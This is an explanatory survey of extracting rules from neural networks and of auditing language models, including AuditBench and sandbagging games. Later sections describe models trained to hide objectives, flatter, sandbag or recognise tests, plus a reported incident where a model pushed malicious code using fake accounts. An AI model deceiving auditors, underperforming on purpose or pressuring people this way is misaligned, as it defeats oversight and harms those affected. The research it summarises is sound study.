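Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE, which learns rules from the activations in a network's hidden layers, with a black-box baseline that simply runs the tree learner C5.0 on the network's answers. Their six tasks were the artificial one with ten numbers, two that predict the type of a breast tumour from gene activity, two from particle physics, and the recognition of 26 letters. They ran both methods on the same laptop with five-fold cross-validation and reported the best setting they found for each:

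| Task | Fidelity, black-box | Fidelity, ECLAIRE | Rules, black-box | Rules, ECLAIRE | Time, black-box | Time, ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 53.0% | 91.4% | 1 | 87 | 0.2 s | 4 s |
| Tumours, ER type | 93.0% | 94.7% | 22 | 48 | 21 s | 61 s |
| Tumours, tissue type | 89.3% | 89.4% | 13 | 30 | 17 s | 54 s |
| Particles, MAGIC | 85.4% | 87.4% | 58 | 396 | 3 s | 58 s |
| Particles, MiniBooNE | 94.1% | 94.6% | 151 | 1,485 | 87 s | 2,931 s |
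| Letters | 60.3% | 55.7% | 468 | 1,219 | 5 s | 473 s |

On the tumour and particle tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity was between 0.1 and 2 percentage points higher, but it returned 2 to 10 times as many rules and took 3 to 34 times as long, even though it could use six processor threads at once. On the letters, it was less faithful and took about 100 times as long.

High fidelity also means little on the tissue-type task, where 91.3% of patients belong to one class. Always predicting that class would be more accurate than either set of rules.

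The white-box method is clearly better only on the artificial task. The right answer there depends on whether the first two numbers round to different values, so no single condition has any information gain. C5.0 therefore found no useful first test and returned one default rule.

But an analyst could solve this problem without the hidden layers. The analyst could query the network on 20 random inputs, then redraw one number at a time and query it again. Each input has ten numbers, so this takes 220 queries. Redrawing either of the first two numbers would flip the answer about half the time, while redrawing any other number would rarely flip it. A tree that tests the first two numbers at 0.5 then needs only four rules. Those rules are always right, so their fidelity equals the network's accuracy of 96.6%, which is higher than the fidelity of ECLAIRE's 87 rules.

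Two older white-box methods, an improved DeepRED and its relative REM-D, often did worse than the black-box baseline. Their fidelity was about 81% on MAGIC and 86% to 87% on MiniBooNE, but only 4% on the letters, about the same as guessing. Both methods replace conditions layer by layer, so errors can build up. On larger tasks, the researchers also had to prune the rules heavily to finish within six hours.

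A hybrid of black-box and white-box extraction did best on the letters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues raised ECLAIRE's fidelity to 64.7% by letting it learn rules directly from the inputs as well as from the hidden layers, but its 1,842 rules still disagreed with the network on more than a third of the letters.

### Fidelity on a network's mistakes

People often extract rules to understand a model's mistakes, so Lal and Mithal also measured fidelity on just the test cases the network got wrong. They compared NN2Rules, whose full list of rules always agrees with the network, with a simplified version of TREPAN that generates no inputs of its own. They also tested NN2Rules's shortened list, which keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training example. Each network had nine hidden units and chose between two classes.

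| | Income | Contraception | Nursery admission | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fidelity on all test cases* | | | | |
| Simplified TREPAN | 94.9% | 93.6% | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| Shortened list | 99.2% | 95.9% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| *Fidelity on the network's mistakes* | | | | |
| Simplified TREPAN | 85.5% | 90.4% | 87.5% | 38.5% |
| Shortened list | 98.2% | 93.3% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| *Rules for the positive answer* | | | | |
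| Full list | 12,802 | 2,064 | 280 | 182 |
| Shortened list | 553 | 134 | 242 | 163 |

The tree for the car data agreed with the network on 95.1% of all test cases but on only 38.5% of the network's mistakes. Because there were only two classes, the tree was right whenever it disagreed with a wrong answer, so it corrected most of the mistakes that an auditor would want to see. The 38.5% figure matches 5 out of 13, so it probably comes from very few cases.

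Lal and Mithal argue that black-box methods are badly suited to explaining such mistakes, because a network often errs where it had little training data, and a surrogate learned from the same data has few examples there too. This argument is weaker for black-box methods that generate extra inputs, but it also applies to the shortened list, which uses the training data to decide which rules to keep. On the nursery data, that list matched only 53.1% of the network's mistakes, compared with 87.5% for the tree. Only the full list is reliable on every mistake, and it can contain thousands of rules.

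### When is a simple tree enough?

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the conditions under which simple black-box extraction suffices. They used 20 problems and mostly small networks with two hidden layers of five units, and compared three kinds of tree:

- a black-box tree from C5, which tests one feature at a time
- an exact conversion of the network
- a hybrid called Extended C-Net, which learns a C5 tree from the last hidden layer and uses the weights to rewrite its conditions in terms of the inputs

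Averaged over the 20 problems, fidelity was 95.3% for the black-box trees and 96.9% for the hybrid. The black-box tree had the higher fidelity on five problems. The results varied a lot, as these four problems show:

| | Room occupancy | Balance scale | Particle collisions | Simulated sheepdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fidelity* | | | | |
| Black-box | 99.95% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 94.2% |
| Hybrid | 99.96% | 97.5% | 86.8% | 99.5% |
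| Exact | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *Number of rules* | | | | |
| Black-box | 2.5 | 19.0 | 86.4 | 791.3 |
| Hybrid | 2.1 | 9.2 | 43.1 | 136.5 |
| Exact | 13.5 | 20.4 | 109.9 | 232.0 |
| *Conditions per rule* | | | | |
| Black-box | 1.2 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Hybrid | 6.0 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Exact | 11.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |

For room occupancy, two or three rules with about one condition each describe the network almost perfectly. The exact tree adds 0.05 percentage points of fidelity, but its rules have 11 conditions, each a weighted sum. For a network that steers a sheepdog towards scattered sheep, the black-box tree is the hardest to read because it needs nearly 800 rules.

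Nguyen and colleagues plotted the data in two dimensions and found that the black-box tree did well where a straight line nearly separates the classes. They recommend C5 for such problems and the other two methods for classes with complicated boundaries.

This is only a rough guide, because the direction of the line matters too. If a network refuses everyone whose debt is above half their income, a straight line separates the two classes perfectly. But a tree that tests debt and income separately can only approximate that line with a staircase, unless the analyst adds the ratio of debt to income as a feature.

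C5 was much faster than exact conversion on datasets with fewer than 21,000 records. It was slower on datasets with hundreds of thousands of records or more, because it has to process them all, while exact conversion uses only the network's weights. But the time exact conversion takes grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. On the particle-collision data, it took 2 seconds for a network with 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for one with 20, and 24 days for one with 30.

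Explaining a single prediction avoids this growth. An analyst with the weights can see which units are active for that input and write down the exact rule for that pattern of active units. This took 0.0035 seconds on average, less time than LIME or Anchors took.

### Twelve methods on random forests

A random forest is hard to interpret because it has many trees, though each is readable on its own. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, November 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested 12 methods on forests of 500 trees. It used 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and ten-fold cross-validation on 67 real datasets, 28 with a numerical outcome and 39 with classes.

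Nine of the methods are black-box, since they learn only from the forest's predictions. Three of these (SIRUS, Node Harvest and RuleFit) get their rules from trees, but they grow those trees themselves. Where possible, the researchers limited the size of the surrogates, usually by requiring each leaf to contain at least 10% of the training data. The table gives the number of decisions in the simulations, where a decision is a split, a condition in a rule or a coefficient:

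| Method | Surrogate | Decisions, numerical outcome | Decisions, classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fitted to predictions only* | | | |
| OC-CART | Tree | Under 10 | 5–9 |
| CTree | Tree with statistically tested splits | Under 10 | 5–9 |
| MOB | Tree with statistically tested splits | Under 10 | Not tested |
| SLIM | Tree with a linear formula in each leaf | Under 10 | Not tested |
| GUIDE | Tree with a linear formula in each leaf | Often no splits | Not tested |
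| Linear model | One weighted sum | Up to 77 | Not tested |
| SIRUS | Weighted list of frequent rules | 14–15 | Not tested |
| Node Harvest | Weighted average of overlapping rules | Up to 103 | Not tested |
| RuleFit | Rules plus linear terms | Under 10 | 5–9 |
| *Using the forest's trees* | | | |
| MRT | The forest's most typical tree | Up to 671 | 25–76 |
| ART | A new tree built to resemble the forest's trees | 3–4 | 2–5 |
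| inTrees | Ordered list of rules from the forest | Under 10 | 5–9 |

The counts for SLIM and GUIDE leave out the coefficients in their leaves, so these surrogates are more complicated than they look.

For numerical outcomes, black-box methods reproduced the forest's predictions best. SLIM had the smallest error on 23 of the 28 real datasets, and a black-box method was best in every simulated setting with a numerical outcome. For categorical outcomes, inTrees had the best average rank, followed by CTree and OC-CART. The best method was inTrees on the smallest datasets and those with the most variables, CTree on datasets with few variables, and OC-CART on the largest datasets.

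The win for inTrees is more impressive because the method assigns an answer to each rule from the true outcomes instead of the forest's predictions, which should make it harder to agree with the forest. However, only three of the nine black-box methods were compared on classification, which makes the win less impressive. The available software for the other six handled only numerical outcomes or, in the case of SIRUS, numerical outcomes and two-class problems.

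Speed did not separate the black-box methods from the white-box ones either. OC-CART was the fastest surrogate method. The slowest were RuleFit (black-box) and ART (white-box), each with a median time of about a minute on the real numerical datasets. Both exceeded the 24-hour limit on some datasets with several hundred thousand records. Node Harvest failed for other reasons and returned results for only 13 of the 28 numerical datasets.

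### Agreement in predictions and agreement in variables

Mairhöfer and colleagues also measured whether a surrogate uses the same variables as the forest. They calculated the share of variables on which the surrogate and each of the forest's trees differ, then averaged it over the trees. For example, if there are ten variables, and the surrogate uses income and debt while a tree uses income, debt and age, the two differ on one variable out of ten, or 10%.

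On the real datasets, MRT matched the forest's variables best, partly because it chooses the tree whose variables are most similar to those of the other trees. SIRUS came second for numerical outcomes and inTrees for classes. So a black-box method can also do well on this measure. In the numerical simulations, Node Harvest had the best average rank.

The method closest to the forest in its choice of variables was often not the closest in its predictions. In one simulation, the outcome depended on eight of 100 variables. MRT came closest to the forest in its choice of variables but furthest from it in its predictions. It used all 100 variables, while Node Harvest used seven of the eight relevant ones and no others.

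MRT gives the more accurate picture of the forest here, because the forest does split on irrelevant variables. At each split, the algorithm considers only ten randomly chosen variables out of 100. About 42% of the time, none of those ten is among the eight that matter, so the tree has to split on an irrelevant variable or stop. Node Harvest's choice of variables is more useful for learning about the data, but it is misleading about how the forest was built.

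The measure ignores thresholds, and a variable that appears in one unimportant split counts as much as one that decides every prediction. The effects of many splits on irrelevant variables probably cancel out when the forest averages its trees, so a surrogate that omits those splits may describe the forest's behaviour well while differing from its structure.

In another simulation, with 20 variables and only 100 training examples, the class depended on an "exclusive or" of two variables. RuleFit agreed best with the forest's predictions, but the variables it used differed a lot from the forest's. ART and inTrees predicted almost as well and used exactly the two relevant variables. As in the artificial task for ECLAIRE, looking inside the model helped most when two features mattered only in combination.

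### Automata from recurrent networks

The comparison is different for recurrent networks because black-box and white-box methods can both use L* and the same membership queries. They differ in how they look for counterexamples.

Earlier white-box methods extracted an automaton from the network's hidden states. In 1996, Christian Omlin and Lee Giles divided the range of each hidden value into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as a possible state. With two intervals per value, their network's eight hidden values give 256 combinations, and 100 hidden values would give about 1.3×10³⁰. Other researchers grouped a sample of hidden states into clusters, but they had to guess the number of clusters in advance.

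Weiss and colleagues avoid both problems by starting with a single group of hidden states and adding others one at a time, only where queries show a group is too broad. They report extracting useful automata from networks on which the earlier methods fail. Some of these networks had classified every training and test sequence correctly, yet the search quickly found other sequences the networks misclassified.

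The method produces two automata, and the one built from hidden states was often less accurate than the one L* learned from queries. Weiss and colleagues suspect that L* benefits from its table of endings. The hidden states were more useful for finding counterexamples than for describing the network.

The search doesn't always finish. For some networks, the two automata kept disagreeing and grew to more than 30,000 states, so the researchers set limits on time or size. They also always return the shortest counterexample available, because long ones often made the automaton much larger without making it more accurate. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud propose a variant that divides the hidden states with flat boundaries.

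Weiss and colleagues considered random sequences as an alternative but expected them to be slow once the automaton is nearly right. Black-box testing can do better than random sequences, however. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), use conformance testing, in which the proposed automaton guides the choice of tests. In its classic form, each test has three parts:

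1. an access word that leads to one of the automaton's states
2. a middle part of a few arbitrary letters
3. an ending that distinguishes between states

Tests that cover all middle parts of up to k + 1 letters are certain to expose a wrong automaton if the target behaves like an automaton with at most k more states than the proposed one. For a proposed automaton with five states, four endings and two letters, allowing for ten missing states takes 5 × 4,095 × 4 = 81,900 tests. If the alphabet has 38 characters instead, as in email addresses, allowing for just two missing states takes about 1.1 million tests. A recurrent network may not behave like any finite automaton, so no value of k is certain to be large enough. A tester can also draw the middle parts at random, which saves time but gives up the guarantee.

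Muškardin and colleagues found counterexamples to automata that other extraction methods had accepted, including methods that use the network's hidden states. A hidden-state check can miss such errors because it compares two automata, and both can differ from the network in the same way. In this case, well-chosen queries produced a more accurate description of the network than access to its hidden states did.

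Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) applied black-box testing in a competition on extracting simple models from recurrent networks and transformers. They compared L* with the Kearns-Vazirani learner (KV). Both return the same automaton if testing finds every counterexample. L* needs fewer rounds and depends less on the tests. KV adds states one at a time, which makes it easier to stop early when no finite automaton can describe the model.

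### Two rule sets that fit the same data

None of these fidelity scores can establish that a surrogate gives the model's reasons. Suppose that in a bank's records, everyone over 65 is retired and everyone else is working. An analyst extracts two sets of rules from the bank's network:

- Set A: if an applicant has a low income and is retired, then refuse. Otherwise, approve.
- Set B: if an applicant has a low income and is over 65, then refuse. Otherwise, approve.

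| Applicant | Number in the records | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, retired, over 65 | 120 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Low income, working, 65 or under | 180 | Approve | Approve |
| Higher income, retired, over 65 | 80 | Approve | Approve |
| Higher income, working, 65 or under | 620 | Approve | Approve |
| Low income, retired, 65 or under | 0 | Refuse | Approve |
| Low income, working, over 65 | 0 | Approve | Refuse |

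The two sets agree on all 1,000 applicants, so if one has 100% fidelity on these records, the other does too. But only set B treats people differently because of their age, which may be illegal. No learner that sees only the records can determine which set describes the network.

A black-box method that makes up inputs can settle this with two queries. The analyst asks about a retired applicant of 50 and a working applicant of 70, both with low incomes:

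| Retired, aged 50 | Working, aged 70 | What triggers a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Approve | Retirement |
| Approve | Refuse | Age |
| Refuse | Refuse | Either one |
| Approve | Approve | Only both together |

(This assumes that the network treats other low-income applicants of the same kind alike.) Whether a model uses a feature, meaning that changing the feature can change the output, therefore depends on the model's behaviour, and queries can often determine it. The forest surrogates in the November 2026 study could not do this because their learners were never given the forest's outputs for new combinations.

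Queries can't reveal how a model computes its answers. One network might have a single hidden unit that detects retired applicants with low incomes, while another spreads the same calculation over 20 units. If the two networks give the same answer to every possible input, no query can distinguish them. The difference has no effect on who gets a loan, but it matters to an engineer who wants to change one part of the network.

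### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin argues against explaining black boxes after the fact in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a surrogate can't be completely faithful, because then it would be equivalent to the original model and nobody would need both. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and a user doesn't know which. For decisions about loans, bail or medical treatment, Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start.

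Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica fitted a model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model could represent. Race is correlated with both, so, as in the example of the retired applicants, it could improve the model's fit even if COMPAS never uses it.

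Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

Exact conversion shows that complete fidelity is possible, which contradicts Rudin's argument taken literally. But exact conversion of the census network produced 12,802 rules, too many to serve as a readable replacement. Where a short list of rules is nearly exact, as for room occupancy, Rudin's question is a good one, because it is hard to see why anyone would keep the network.

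Extraction can also produce the readable model that Rudin recommends, if a decision tree learns better from a network's answers than from the true labels. The evidence is mixed. Across the nine real datasets in the ECLAIRE and NN2Rules studies, the tree that learned from the network was more accurate than the tree that learned from the true labels on five, less accurate on three and equally accurate on one.

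The strongest reply to Rudin is that sometimes we only need to know how a model behaves. An auditor usually can't choose the model a bank uses. To check whether the bank refuses older applicants more often than similar younger ones, the auditor needs to know what the network decides, not how its hidden units produce those decisions.

An auditor also doesn't have to rely on the surrogate's fidelity, because they can test its rules directly. Bastani and colleagues used patient data to check what they inferred from their diabetes tree. A bank's auditor can likewise test an extracted rule, such as "if an applicant has a low income and is retired, then refuse", on 300 new applicants who meet its conditions.

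## Are queries enough to explain large language models?

A large language model takes text and returns text. An auditor can query it like the bank's network, but it lacks much of what made that network manageable.

A large language model's input has no natural list of features. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 100-word request can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms, and a fixed template like the one in the BERT study covers only a few of them. The output is open-ended too, so the analyst must choose which property of a reply the rules should predict, such as whether it contains criticism.

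The same request can also produce different replies, because the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and uses those probabilities to pick one at random.

Queries also cost money. At an assumed price of one cent each, the 630,000 queries for a TREPAN tree with 31 internal nodes would cost $6,300, while the 300 queries that check a finished surrogate would cost $3. If each query were a long task for an AI agent and cost $10, even that check would cost $3,000.

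Finally, outsiders usually can't see the weights. Some developers publish theirs, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models secret.

### Testing a rule written in plain language

Without a feature list, an investigator can write the rule as an ordinary sentence and test it as follows:

1. Propose a rule.
2. Write inputs for which the rule makes a prediction, including some for which rival rules predict something else.
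3. Query the model on these inputs.
4. Have a judge, who may be a person or another language model, record whether each reply has the property in question.
5. Calculate how often the rule's predictions match the judge's records. This is the rule's fidelity on these inputs.
6. Revise the rule if necessary, and test the new version on new inputs.

Suppose the target is a model that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to behave normally with everyone else. An investigator who doesn't know this collects 50 research proposals with obvious flaws. The investigator sends each proposal four times, changing only a sentence about who wrote it, and considers three rules:

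- Rule A: the model never criticises a proposal.
- Rule B: the model never criticises people who work at AI companies, but criticises everyone else.
- Rule C: the model never criticises researchers at Anthropic, but criticises everyone else.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Author of the proposal | Replies without criticism | Rule A predicts | Rule B predicts | Rule C predicts |
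|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 4 of 50 | Praise | Criticism | Criticism |
| University researcher | 3 of 50 | Praise | Criticism | Criticism |
| Researcher at another AI company | 5 of 50 | Praise | Praise | Criticism |
| Researcher at Anthropic | 47 of 50 | Praise | Praise | Praise |
| Fidelity | | 29.5% | 72.5% | 92.5% |

A rule that the model always criticises would score 70.5%, so Rule B's score is less impressive than it looks. Rule C is clearly the best of the four, but it could still be too narrow, because the model may also flatter Anthropic's accountants. Another 50 queries would settle whether it does.

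Rule C fails on 15 of the 200 replies, either because the model behaves randomly or because the rule is incomplete. Repeating the queries helps to tell which. If the same few proposals go uncriticized every time, something about them affects the model's replies, and the rule should include it. If different ones go uncriticized each time, the model is behaving randomly, and no rule that predicts a single answer for each input can do much better. The judge's mistakes also limit the score, so even a perfect rule would score only 95% if the judge mislabeled 5% of replies.

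The investigator found rule C only because a quarter of the queries mentioned Anthropic. If one user in 1,000 mentioned the company, rule C would beat "the model always criticises" by less than 0.1 percentage points, and an investigator who read a few hundred ordinary conversations would probably never think of it.

### Which tools find a planted behaviour?

Sheshadri and colleagues note that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right hypothesis. Several experiments have therefore measured how well auditors find a behaviour planted in a model.

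In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that developers use to score replies during training, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included inspecting the model's internals, attacking it with unusual prompts and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. This suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team was limited to queries, and it lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the result can't show how much of the difference came from access to the weights.

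Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of tool more directly in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One of their models plays a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word that it has learned not to reveal. Another language model, the auditor, tries to guess the word from a tool's output.

In prefilling, a black-box method, the researcher writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret word is", and the model finishes it. White-box tools are used to search for the word in the model's activations. An earlier study, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), used the logit lens, which shows what a model would output if it stopped at a middle layer. While a model was giving hints about the word "smile", that word had a high probability around layers 30 to 37, though the model never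 wrote it.

White-box tools consistently did better than showing the auditor only the model's inputs and outputs, but the best black-box attacks did better still. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret internally, so the activations often don't contain it. They also warn that how researchers plant a secret can determine the result. One version of the training biased the activations towards the secret word, which made white-box tools unrealistically effective.

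AuditBench is the largest of these experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with public weights. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. One method gave the model evasive replies to imitate, and the other also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

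The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct. The auditor investigated each target model 16 times in each of 13 settings, for a total of 11,648 runs.

Three of the black-box tools were prefilling, text completion (the target continues plain text outside the chat format) and user sampling (the target writes the user's next message instead of a reply). Each also had a "scaffolded" version, in which an auxiliary model writes many varied prompts for the tool and the agent receives all the results.

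| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

Honesty steering adds a pattern associated with honest answers to the target's activations. It lowered the success rate because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. The other four white-box tools were a second kind of steering, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders (which split activations into features that a person may be able to name) and activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words). The average effect of all five depended on how the researchers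 had trained the target:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | 6.7 points better |
| Conversations | Imitation only | About the same |
| Documents | Also penalising confessions | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Also penalising confessions | 3.8 points worse |

The best black-box tools beat the white-box ones even in the first row, but their lead also depends on how the model was trained. Scaffolded text completion, which asks a model to continue a document, succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Given its overall rate of 58.0%, it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The method works well if a model learned its behaviour from documents, but an auditor can't count on that. On the hardest group, models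 trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Each tool's contribution is clearer in the results for individual behaviours. The model in the worked example flatters Anthropic researchers, but this was rarely apparent in ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

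For a model sceptical of AI regulation, plain chat succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8 by showing features related to AI governance, and activation oracles raised it to 14. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each reached 15.

Much of the difference between tools comes from how well the agent used them. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use plain text completion, it never did. In another case, sparse autoencoders showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The target's hidden behaviour was to write programs that pass only the given tests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed it. A more capable agent might get more out of the same white-box evidence.

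AuditBench's setup also favours the auditor. Every model has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often a tool would raise a false alarm about a normal model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planting behaviours through narrow training may make them easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform deliberately on certain tasks and left the others normal, and another team had to identify which were underperforming. Queries failed because a model that convincingly imitates a weaker one gives the same answers as a model that really is weaker. Classifiers trained on the models' activations were more promising but also unreliable. Further training worked best at restoring hidden abilities, and a single correct demonstration of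 a task was enough to restore them fully. But further training sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

### Is black-box access sufficient for an audit?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries are not enough. Queries show how a model behaves on the inputs someone tried, which is a poor basis for conclusions about other inputs. An auditor with access to gradients can search for harmful inputs much more efficiently than by trial and error. One who can train the model further may uncover abilities that it doesn't normally show, as in the sandbagging game. Black-box auditors also can't test the parts of a system separately, and their findings give developers little help in fixing a fault. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see training data, documentation and internal test results too, to help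 them decide where to look.

Giving auditors access to a model's weights could lead to theft. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work on the company's premises, or use an interface that runs white-box tools without releasing the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a more favourable view of queries. It describes black-box access as "minimally necessary" for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system that is faithful to how the system behaves in use. Black-box access also reduces some of the risks that come with stronger forms of access. This argument supports always granting black-box access, but it doesn't settle when auditors need more.

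AuditBench is better evidence against Casper and colleagues, since the black-box tools did best. However, it measures what one small agent achieved with the tools of early 2026, whereas Casper and colleagues discuss what access makes possible. The best tools also required more access than an ordinary user has. Text completion and user sampling both require control over the format of the prompt, which a company that sells access to its model through a chat window may not allow.

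White-box access also offers less for language models than for small networks. With a perceptron, one addition proves that a rule holds for every input, but the internal tools in these experiments provide no such proof. A sparse autoencoder might indicate that a model is representing something about regulation, but the auditor must still query the model to find out what it does. Access to the weights helps the auditor choose which rules to test, but testing them still requires queries.

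In late 2026, some outside evaluators got much deeper access than before. A year earlier, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave testers early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read the models' written reasoning. OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. As late as October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had to rely entirely on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic could have vetoed their review.

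The pressure for change came partly from incidents such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught such incidents, because they arise much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures and monitoring, which no query to the model can reveal.

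On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of staff access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's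 staff can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and some of OpenAI's internal evaluations. They may not publish results about internal-only models, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to employee-like access.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

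Much of this new access is to documents, transcripts and people rather than to weights. It fits what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. It may help auditors more than access to activations would, because they can learn from it which behaviours to look for.

The public still has to take much of the result on trust. In November, METR published its first high-access report on Anthropic, about how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By contrast, anyone with access to the same model can retest a rule derived from queries, provided the investigators publish their prompts.

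### When the model treats a query as a test

Language models can recognise that someone may be testing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

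For rule extraction, test awareness acts like a hidden feature that is "yes" for nearly every query but may be "no" in real use. Suppose a model follows the rule "if this looks like a test, refuse to help with fraud; otherwise, help." An auditor whose queries all look like tests will extract the rule "refuse to help with fraud". That rule matches every test response but fails to predict that the model will help with fraud when a request doesn't look like a test. More queries of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in the rule without revealing the error.

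The bound for a finished surrogate shows how much information is lost when a model suspects it is being tested. If an auditor runs 300 scenarios and the model suspects a test in 96% of them, only 12 scenarios remain without suspicion. Even if the rule is right in all 12, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in less than about 22% of such cases. Collecting 300 scenarios without suspicion would require running about 7,500. Those scenarios may also differ from real use in other ways, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

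However, a model may represent a situation as a possible test and still behave as it would have otherwise. Anthropic tried to measure the effect by having an investigator with white-box tools examine transcripts from its automated audits. A judge then scored whether the model internally treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures but objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

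This uncertainty has already made some test results hard to interpret. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

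Bad behaviour in a test remains informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is a simulation. A model that wrongly dismisses its targets as simulated on poor grounds in a test might do the same in real use. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence.

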